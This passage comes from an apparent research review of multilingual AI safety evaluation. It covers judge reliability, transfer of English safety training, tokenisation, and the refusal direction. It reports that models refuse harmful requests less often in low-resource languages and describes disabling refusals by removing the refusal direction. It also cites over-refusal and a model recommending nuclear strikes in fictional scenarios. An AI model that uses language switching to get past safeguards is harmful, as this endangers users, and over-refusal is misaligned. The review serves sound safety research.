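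The 1% figure is less certain for Swahili and Javanese, the two languages where results on individual requests most often differed from English, because no native speakers rated those translations. Where both automatic measures and native-speaker ratings were available, they agreed only weakly, and such noise makes any correlation look smaller than it is.

Even a faithful translation may not convey the same request. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ, and the reviewers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI. In five of the 12, the wording was correct but sounded less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal than in English. The sample was small and chosen for its extreme values, and the researchers consider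 cultural mismatch only a plausible contributor. The law can differ as well. The Canadian team judged its Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation did not test it.

Localising prompts removes the foreign references but doesn't change the harmful-response rate in a consistent direction. In the eight languages for which Neuwinger and colleagues show results, localisation raised the rate for Apertus-8B in all eight and lowered it in most for the other three models.

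Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording of the 315 MultiJail requests, and it rated 45 of them (14%) benign or mostly harmless. In one, the user asks how to stop criminals from using their credit card details. A model that refuses this question is scored as safe, so the test partly rewards over-refusal. These ambiguous requests did not have higher values of τ, so they probably distort the absolute rates more than the gap between languages.

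MultiJail is not the only test set with this problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests about political activity from another well-known test set, which was meant to contain only violations of AI companies' policies. They considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted.

### When the model does not understand

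In some tests, a low harmful-response rate reflects a lack of ability. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes requests for song lyrics that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all, not because of its refusal training. The paper therefore compares languages using only the 75 requests that the model could attempt in all six. For a similar reason, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* treats a lower harmful-response rate than in English as a sign of safety only after checking it against a second measure.

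How researchers count incoherent answers can matter more than the choice of grader. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same 3,150 answers from Llama 3 8B. Neither marked any English answers as incoherent, but in Swahili GPT-4o marked 94 and Claude 71. Of the 311 Swahili answers it graded, GPT-4o marked 129 (41%) as harmful, and Claude's rate was 42%. Excluding the incoherent answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, raises the rates to 59% for GPT-4o and 55% for Claude. Both calculations are defensible. The first estimates how often a user gets a harmful answer, and the second estimates how often an intelligible answer is harmful. With either method, the rate in Swahili is far higher than in English, where it was about 3%.

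Zhang and colleagues could leave out the zeros without much effect because their large commercial models rarely produced gibberish. A study of small models in low-resource languages is hard to interpret if it reports only one of the two figures.

### How reliable are the judges?

People and LLM judges disagree more in some languages than in others. In the institutes' joint exercise, the judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The amount of training data does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which makes a model look safer than it is. Some of the variation may also come from the annotators, since each language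 had its own small group and some groups may have been stricter.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for Canada's AI safety institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) machine-translated the same English answers into five languages and gave all six versions to six LLM judges. Pairs of judges agreed on whether answers about violence and crime were safe 92% of the time in English and 90% in Telugu. But most of these answers were safe, and two judges who each called 95% of answers safe at random would agree about 90% of the time. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 56 such answers per language and the Telugu came from Google Translate.

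The same judges had almost no agreement beyond chance on whether advice in regulated fields such as finance was safe, even in English. They also interpreted "cultural sensitivity" so differently that their agreement was close to zero in every language. Judges have no shared definition of the term, so a judge fluent in Telugu would have the same problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2025 test in 28 languages in which models used as judges had trouble recognising subtle harms such as microaggressions.

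*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate. Five models judged the same answers in up to 20 languages per task, including question answering and summarisation. Each judge's consistency across languages averaged about 0.3 on a similar scale, and was worst in low-resource languages. Larger models and models with extra multilingual training were not clearly better. But Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so a good judge would approve nearly all of them, and the correction for chance then lowers the score sharply for each mistake. GPT-3.5 approved 98% of the correct answers in one task and still scored only 0.14. The models are also old, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

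Checks on safety grading itself have had better results. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's agreement with 18 bilingual annotators was 0.64 on 3,000 answers in South Asian languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports higher scores when the choice is only between safe and unsafe, with 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them. For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled 100 answers in each language, and their agreement with each other was 0.86 in English but only 0.70 in Bengali.

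Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's grading in two ways. Two of them graded 300 answers, using Google Translate for most languages, and their agreement with GPT-5.2 was above 0.8 overall and perfect in Swahili. But they graded only 30 answers per language, so even perfect agreement is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. They also had judges from three companies grade 9,450 answers, and agreement was 0.78 in English, 0.80 in Korean and 0.66 in Javanese. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the measured harmful-response rate of GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%. The researchers call such shifts small, but this one is larger than the whole spread among the GPT configurations, whose rates ranged from 4.2% to 6.6%.

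Judge errors of this size can't explain a jump from 3% in English to 41% in Swahili, but they could easily produce or hide a difference of three or four points, and many of the gaps reported for newer models are not much larger. Few researchers check for these errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language processing that mention LLM judges. Only 33 of them use the judges to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those rely on a single judge.

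### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two harmful-response rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately.

Many comparisons fail the first condition because the researchers count attempts differently. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time in each of ten languages, independently, a study that counts a request as answered when any of the ten languages works will report a rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The 79% figures for GPT-4 in 2023 were counted this way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise distinguishes such choices about attempts and totals from the accuracy of the judge.

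The second condition is harder to meet, even with the same judge throughout. Let r be the true harmful-response rate, d the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will then be, on average,

d × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers 50% of the time, graded by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. It detects 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

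Their example concerns two systems, but the formula applies equally to one system in two languages. False alarms matter most when few answers are harmful. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 5% in both English and Telugu, and the judge detects 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 8% in Telugu, the measured rates are 5.5% and 12.1%, and the model appears more than twice as dangerous in Telugu. A judge that misses harmful answers hidden behind a warning makes the model look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts with human ones on 4,000 answers from two models and found it about equally accurate on both, but equal accuracy does not guarantee equal false-alarm rates, so the comparison can still be distorted.

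### What a sound multilingual test needs

Testers should remove doubtful requests from the English set before translation, leaving only clearly harmful ones. Native speakers then need to check that each translation keeps the harm as well as the literal meaning. The test also needs harmless requests, to measure over-refusal. Each request needs several attempts, particularly in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found models' replies to the same request least consistent. The institutes graded a single run in each language and recommend several in future.

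Results should list incoherent answers in a separate column, along with the total number of answers, so that readers can calculate the rate with or without them. Human graders should also check a sample in every language, large enough to estimate d and f. The true rate is then (m − f)/(d − f), where m is the measured rate. For the Telugu example, this gives (12.1 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 5%. Grading answers in the original language also helps, since preliminary experiments for *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* found this more accurate than translating them back into English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends that developers who claim to have tested a model in 14 languages state, for each language, how many items there were, where they came from and whether anyone verified them.

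Zhang and colleagues know of no test set whose requests are written by native speakers, comparable across languages and unambiguous. The first two requirements conflict, since a request that a Hausa speaker writes about life in Kano has no exact English counterpart. Neuwinger and colleagues compromise by using templates that change only the local references within a fixed frame, but the frames were originally written in English.

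## What English-only safety training carries over to other languages

Developers rarely publish which languages their safety data is in, so tests of finished models can't show how much of their caution in Polish or Swahili comes from English examples. Researchers get a clearer answer by training copies of one model on safety data in different languages and testing each copy in all of those languages. Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model.

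### How direct preference optimisation works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the derivation. It starts from the older approach, in which a reward r(x, y) scores the answer y to a request x, and training raises the score while penalising drift from the starting model. The model π that best balances these two aims gives each answer the probability

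π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, β sets how heavily drift counts, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of an answer therefore depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The method also assumes that raters prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ, as before, turns a number into a probability. Both answers belong to the same request, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains no reward model, and DPO adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

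loss = −log σ(β{log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]})

In this example with invented numbers, the prompt is a harmful English request, the preferred answer is a refusal, the rejected answer is a helpful reply, and β is 0.1. The starting model gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the helpful reply −14, so it strongly favours the helpful reply. Before training, both ratios are 1, the part in curly brackets is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves the refusal to −12 and the helpful reply to −24, the refusal has gained 8 and the helpful reply has lost 10. The part in curly brackets is then 18, σ(0.1 × 18) is 0.86, and the loss falls to 0.15.

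This calculation uses only the English request and its two answers, so if the model also starts refusing in Swahili, that is a side effect.

### The strongest case for transfer

By 2024, several studies had found that refusals learned in English carried over poorly to other languages. But in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that English training against toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, carried over well. They used DPO to train six base models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then tested the models in 17 languages, with about 1,000 prompts per language designed to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. A prompt counted as a failure if an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 toxic.

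Averaged over the 17 languages, the failure rate of the smallest model, mGPT, fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it fell from 49–64% to 14–24%. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to their training method for the larger models, which changed less than 2% of the parameters. Transfer also occurred in Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose pretraining text was mostly English, so it did not require a model built for many languages.

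To explain the result, the researchers examined neurons in mGPT. Each neuron in certain layers responds to a pattern in the input and, when active, makes particular next tokens more likely. They found that 36 of 196,608 neurons responded to the toxic prompts and promoted toxic tokens. Some of these neurons promoted words for the same idea in several languages. Suppressing the 36 by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. English DPO training had a similar effect because it made these neurons less active in every language.

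English-only safety training reduced mGPT's toxicity least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in its pretraining. The reduction in each language could be partly predicted from how accurately the model's internal representations matched sentences with their English translations (correlation 0.73).

These results are limited evidence about safety training in general. The models were completing text, so the experiment did not test whether they would refuse a politely worded request for dangerous instructions. The classifier supports only languages with a fair amount of data, which excluded the ones where refusals fail most often. The training also made the models' text less fluent.

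Experiments with reward models also found transfer between languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to train a language model in another. This improved summaries and conversation, and sometimes worked better than a reward model from the target language, according to both human and automatic judges. In a variant, *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) used the reward model to pick the best and worst of four answers to a translated prompt, then trained on those pairs with DPO. These experiments measured how well models follow ordinary instructions, and a reward model that recognises a good summary in Spanish may not recognise a dangerous answer.

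### The cost of detoxifying in English

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) repeated the detoxification experiment with the same kind of English preference data. It compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good examples. The study tested seven models in 20 languages and trained the four that answered reasonably often in the language of the prompt.

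DPO reduced toxicity in all four models, in English and in the other languages. Supervised fine-tuning increased it, even when the examples were the preferred answers from the DPO data. The rejected answers therefore seem to matter, since they show the model what to avoid. For stereotypes, however, supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 sentences written to counter them reduced bias on nearly every test, while DPO on 1,100 pairs worked reliably only for the two Aya models, which their developers had trained on 23 languages.

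English-only safety training that carried over to other languages also made the models less capable in those languages. After DPO detoxification, Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often and the Aya models became less fluent. In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic German text before training and with harmless text that was not in German afterward. The loss was greater after supervised fine-tuning against stereotypes, which sharply reduced the models' ability to answer questions.

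Li and colleagues reported almost no loss of ability, but they tested one model in four languages with multiple-choice questions. A model can choose the right option in Hindi even if it has become worse at writing Hindi.

### Training on one, six, eleven or twelve European languages

The most thorough comparison for refusals is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), which introduces RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Language models wrote the harmful requests, which cover 14 categories of crime in 10 styles. Each request has a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. People checked 1,200 of the pairs and found a valid refusal in every one.

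The experiment started from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had already disabled the models' refusals by removing the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. These models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests. The researchers then trained copies with DPO, using 2,889 examples per language, and tested each copy on 1,400 new requests in every language. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

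| Safety data | Examples | 8B, six high-resource languages | 8B, six low-resource languages | 70B, six high-resource languages | 70B, six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages without English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
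| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Original Llama 3.1 | Not published | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All six low-resource languages have far more digital text than Swahili or Igbo.

English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the 70B model's rate of harmful answers was still 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. With all twelve languages in the training data, the Slovak and Slovenian rates fell to 0.7% and 1.5%. Part of this improvement may come from having twelve times as many examples. The researchers did not test a large English-only set to check this.

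Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani write that the twelve-language mix gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures support this only for the 70B model. The 8B model averaged 3.5% with all twelve languages, 2.5% with English only and 2.1% with the eleven others.

The small model's good result with English-only data is partly misleading, because this training also reduced the share of answers in the user's own language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model nearly always answered in the right language. An English refusal of a Slovenian request counts as safe, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't read English. GPT-OSS-20B, tested without further training, is an extreme example. Its harmful-response rate never exceeded 2%, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

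The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. English training worked best on average, and in seven of the other eleven languages it led to a lower harmful-response rate than training on the language itself. In Portuguese, for example, the rate was 0.4% after English training and 4.9% after Portuguese training. Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. The model trained only on Latvian gave harmful answers to 8% of requests in Latvian and 35% in English. Training on one language often helped in related languages, as with Spanish and Portuguese, but French training left the rate in Italian at 13.4%.

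The training barely reduced general knowledge. Average scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test available in 11 of the languages studied, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. The quality of written answers fell more. The 8B model's fluency and correctness dropped most in the low-resource languages, where it did better if another model translated the request into English and the answer back into the original language. The 70B model mostly became more fluent but less correct.

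RefusEU probably makes transfer look easier than it is. The same generators wrote the training and test requests in the same categories and styles, so the models faced familiar kinds of request in a new language. Llama had also been through Meta's safety training before other developers disabled its refusals, so the English examples may have revived something it had already learned. Every preferred answer in the dataset is a refusal, so the training could also encourage over-refusal, which the main results do not include.

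### Results in Italian

*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only with bilingual supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Most models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual training was not a reliable fix and repeatedly did worse than other methods. Instructions in the prompt were generally effective.

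RefusEU reported a far better result for Italian, with harmful-response rates of 2.9% for the 8B model and 3.7% for the 70B model after English-only training. The training methods may explain the difference. Wu and Brandao's models were trained only on good answers, whereas DPO also trains on bad ones, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found the same contrast between the two methods for toxicity. But this explanation is a guess, because the models, data and tests also differ and nobody has yet run both methods on the same Italian refusal data.

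### The language in which a model reasons

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can train these models on safe reasoning as well as safe answers, and then have to choose a language for the reasoning.

Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, tested this in a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and reasons in the user's language. The training data were about 1,000 English examples with reasoning that explains the refusal. Al Sahili compared four versions of the model in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table gives the average share of safe answers on two test sets.

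| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Requests translated, reasoning in English | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Requests and reasoning translated | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English-only training helped considerably, and translating the requests added another 14.5 points on the first test and 7.8 on the second. Translating the reasoning too added only 2.1 and 1.0 points. Al Sahili concludes that the language of the reasoning matters, but differences this small could be chance in an experiment with one small model, machine translation and an automated judge. The evidence for translating the requests is much stronger. Models trained with translations often did better even on the English tests, possibly because they had more, and more varied, examples.

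A larger study points to a different weakness, that models can reason safely and still give a harmful answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, which often reason in English whatever the language of the request. For harmful requests in six other languages, they replaced each model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version, then let it answer. The average harmful-response rate barely changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma. Qwen gave a harmful answer after safe reasoning on 0.2% of English requests and 6.7% of Nepali ones.

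Poor reasoning therefore explains little of the gap in these two models, which seem to fail when they turn the reasoning into an answer. In most cases the reasoning was probably in English before and after the swap, so the experiment doesn't contradict Al Sahili's and can't show whether reasoning in Nepali would be safer.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* also suggests that the language of the answer matters. Four commercial models received a request in English along with a web page in another language. When they had to answer in English, 50.3% of their answers were harmful, compared with 57.4% when they had to use the language of the page. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

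Reasoning in another language can also make a model more cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on fictional decisions about launching a nuclear attack. Claude Sonnet recommended a strike in 93% of the contested scenarios in English and 17% in Japanese. When the prompt was in English but included an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Language had no effect on five of the other models, because they launched in nearly every condition. The study tested judgements about scenarios rather than refusals, so the result may not apply to requests for dangerous information.

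### When transfer works

How well safety training carries over to other languages depends most clearly on the behaviour being trained. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani also ran their retrained models on two tests of toxic text, and the failure rate fell from about 20% to below 5% with every training mix. The choice of training languages made little difference on these tests, although in tests of refusal it changed the 70B model's rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 0.8%. The neurons that Li and colleagues found may explain this. A model can avoid toxic words by suppressing a few neurons shared across languages, without identifying what the user wants. To refuse a calmly worded request for something dangerous, it has to identify the purpose of the request in that language.

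Distance from English matters less consistently. Li and colleagues saw the most transfer to Germanic and Romance languages, which share much of their vocabulary and script with English. When Neplenbroek and colleagues tested language family, geography and grammar, they found no significant correlation with transfer. They confirmed the link between transfer and matching sentence representations only for Gemma 2 9B. Except in the Aya models, a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, best predicted detoxification, with moderate correlations.

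The 70B model's results after English-only training fit the second account better. Its harmful-response rates were 2.1% in Polish and 3.2% in Czech, but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. All four are Slavic languages about equally far from English, though Polish and Czech have much more text online. This suggests that pretraining limits what safety training can transfer.

The effect of model size on transfer is mixed. The smaller RefusEU model seemed to transfer refusals better, but partly by switching to English. The larger one kept its command of each language, but more of its answers in low-resource languages remained harmful. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data changed how often models comply with requests, more drastically for small models than for larger ones, and that the effect varied with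 the language of the data.

Findings also differ on which language developers should use for safety training. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend detoxifying and debiasing a model in the language where people will use it. In the single-language RefusEU runs, English data usually worked as well or better, at least if a refusal in English counts as a success. Results also vary for languages outside the training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models in six languages, rewarding answers that agreed with the reasoning before them. Neither Swahili nor Javanese was among the six. Qwen's harmful-response rate in Swahili fell from 62.9% to 1.3%, while Gemma's in Javanese fell only from 10.8% to 8.6%.

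*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues that the case for transfer rests heavily on literal translations and on languages with moderate or large resources. This criticism applies to most of the experiments above. Li and colleagues included some prompts written for particular cultures but did not analyse them separately. The RefusEU requests used the same set of categories and styles in every language.

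## How a model recognises a harmful request in different languages

The training experiments show how far refusals learned in English transfer to other languages, but not why the transfer is limited. Several research teams have looked for the reason inside the models by tracing requests through the network's layers, from the input text to the start of the reply, and comparing English with other languages along the way.

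### Cutting text into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama 2). Developers usually build this vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that hardly appears in the sample are split into several.

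*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses a Qwen3 model's tokeniser to compare how many tokens the same sentences need in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English, although the sentences have a similar number of characters. Hindi needs more than four times as many. As a group, languages in the three lowest classes of Joshi and colleagues' scale need more tokens than the rest, but script predicts the number better than class does, and many low-resource languages in Latin letters need far fewer tokens than Hindi. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet its tokeniser breaks them up far more than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't support. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen's tokeniser splits Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Armenian and five other languages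 almost character by character.

Fragmentation could weaken refusals because the model has to assemble an idea such as "weapon" from pieces that also occur in thousands of harmless words. Shah and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the sycophancy they measured in languages almost absent from training, but they did not test it. An unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation, because models refuse harmful requests far less often in Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, than in Thai or Arabic.

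### Thin coverage and the internal use of English

Tokenisation affects how a model reads a language, and pretraining determines how much of that language it learns. Llama 2 was pretrained on two trillion tokens, of which 89.7% were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The Chinese share was still 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to learn usable Chinese. Models have far fewer tokens to learn from in languages with little text on the web.

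A model with so much English in its pretraining might handle other languages by way of English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three sizes of Llama 2. These models represent each token as a list of numbers, which every layer adjusts. The model normally converts the list into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The researchers applied that final conversion after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

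The researchers used prompts with one obvious next word. In one, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "flower", and had to supply the Chinese. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could compare the two probabilities directly. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, while the Chinese word's rose sharply only in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in German, French and Russian. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

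Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2's middle layers more likely represent concepts in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to English, because English dominated the training text. The other reading is that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Under either reading, refusals learned in English could carry over if the early layers connect the non-English words with the right concept. The experiment used single words, mostly nouns, in languages with plenty of text, so it can't show how often that happens in Yoruba. It also tested only a model family from 2023.

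### Safety training in the low-resource languages themselves

If weak refusals in Igbo came only from a lack of Igbo safety examples, adding some should fix them. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this early on in *The Language Barrier*. They first measured the gap between languages in GPT-4, using machine-translated requests. At most 2% of its relevant answers were harmful in each of nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% (Halh Mongolian) to 38% (Igbo) in nine low-resource languages. The average for the low-resource languages is 30%, although the paper's introduction gives 35%. These rates leave out irrelevant answers, which were rare in the high-resource languages but made up 18% to 35% of all answers in the low-resource ones.

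They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on safety examples they had translated from English into other languages, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning guided by a multilingual reward model. They tested it on five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

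| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The paper also reports the size of each improvement, but its figures for the high-resource languages are three points larger than the rates imply, so the rates are safer to rely on. By those rates, the two groups started almost level and the gap between them widened during safety training. Fine-tuning on one low-resource language at a time did not help in either group.

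Reinforcement learning undid part of the earlier progress, probably because the reward model was poor. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, and guessing would give 50%. If a reward model can't tell a refusal from a harmful answer in Igbo, its scores can't train a model to refuse harmful requests in Igbo.

Shen and colleagues had balanced the training data across languages, so they concluded that the problem came from pretraining, which had left the model too weak in the low-resource languages to learn from examples in them. To check, they gave the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual translation data. ALMA's harmful-response rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2, and 55.0% in the high-resource languages, compared with 57.4%. Both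 rates were 2.4 points lower, so the gap between the two groups of languages stayed at 13.2 points.

This is weak evidence that pretraining is the cause, though the idea remains plausible. A fairly small translation model produced the training examples, and if its Kamba was garbled, the examples would teach a model little however much Kamba it had seen. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were also irrelevant (62% in the high-resource languages and 72% in the low-resource ones), so the rates describe a minority of its output. The pretraining explanation is consistent with the more recent RefusEU experiments, in which multilingual safety data did help the 70B Llama in Slovak and Slovenian, which have far more digital text than Igbo or Kamba.

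### The refusal direction

Shen and colleagues could only infer what happened inside the model from its answers. Later teams measured it, mostly by means of the refusal direction. They record the model's internal state (its list of numbers) at one layer, at the end of each request, and calculate:

r = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

Suppose a model represented each request with two numbers instead of thousands. Harmless English requests scatter around the point (1, 2) and harmful ones around (4, 2). The refusal direction is the arrow from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one, so r = (3, 0), which points right. In another language, harmless requests scatter around (−2, 5) and harmful ones around (−1.7, 6), which gives a shorter arrow, (0.3, 1), that points mostly upwards. The two languages' clusters lie in different places,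 but the subtraction cancels whatever a language's harmful and harmless requests have in common.

Researchers compare two such arrows in several ways. Cosine similarity looks only at the angle, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Among thousands of dimensions two unrelated arrows almost always meet at nearly a right angle, so a value of 0.9 is striking. The retained component takes length into account too, and expresses how much of the English arrow the other language reproduces:

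retained component = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. For the arrows above, the top of the fraction is 3 × 0.3 + 0 × 1 = 0.9 and the bottom is 3 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9, so the other language retains 10% of the English direction. The cosine similarity is 0.29. An arrow of (1.5, 0) would have a cosine similarity of 1 but retain only 50%, because it is half as long as the English arrow.

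The direction matters because refusals depend on it. Interventions on it change how often models refuse in many languages.

### Fourteen languages with nearly parallel directions

The strongest claim that languages share this mechanism comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the XSafety test). The researchers translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate and tested three models on 572 harmful requests per language. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English and under 4% in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Russian. The rate was 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text, so scarce data can't be the only influence.

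Refusal directions from different languages were nevertheless nearly parallel, especially at the layer that mattered most for refusal. According to Wang and colleagues, the languages differed in how well the models separated harmful requests from harmless ones, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from requests of its own kind and b its average distance from the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all requests. Two tight clusters far apart score close to 1, and thoroughly mixed clusters score about 0. The table lists these scores beside the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

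| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: answered | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B: answered | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 9.6% | 0.389 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 13.5% | 0.241 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.196 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 21.0% | 0.214 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
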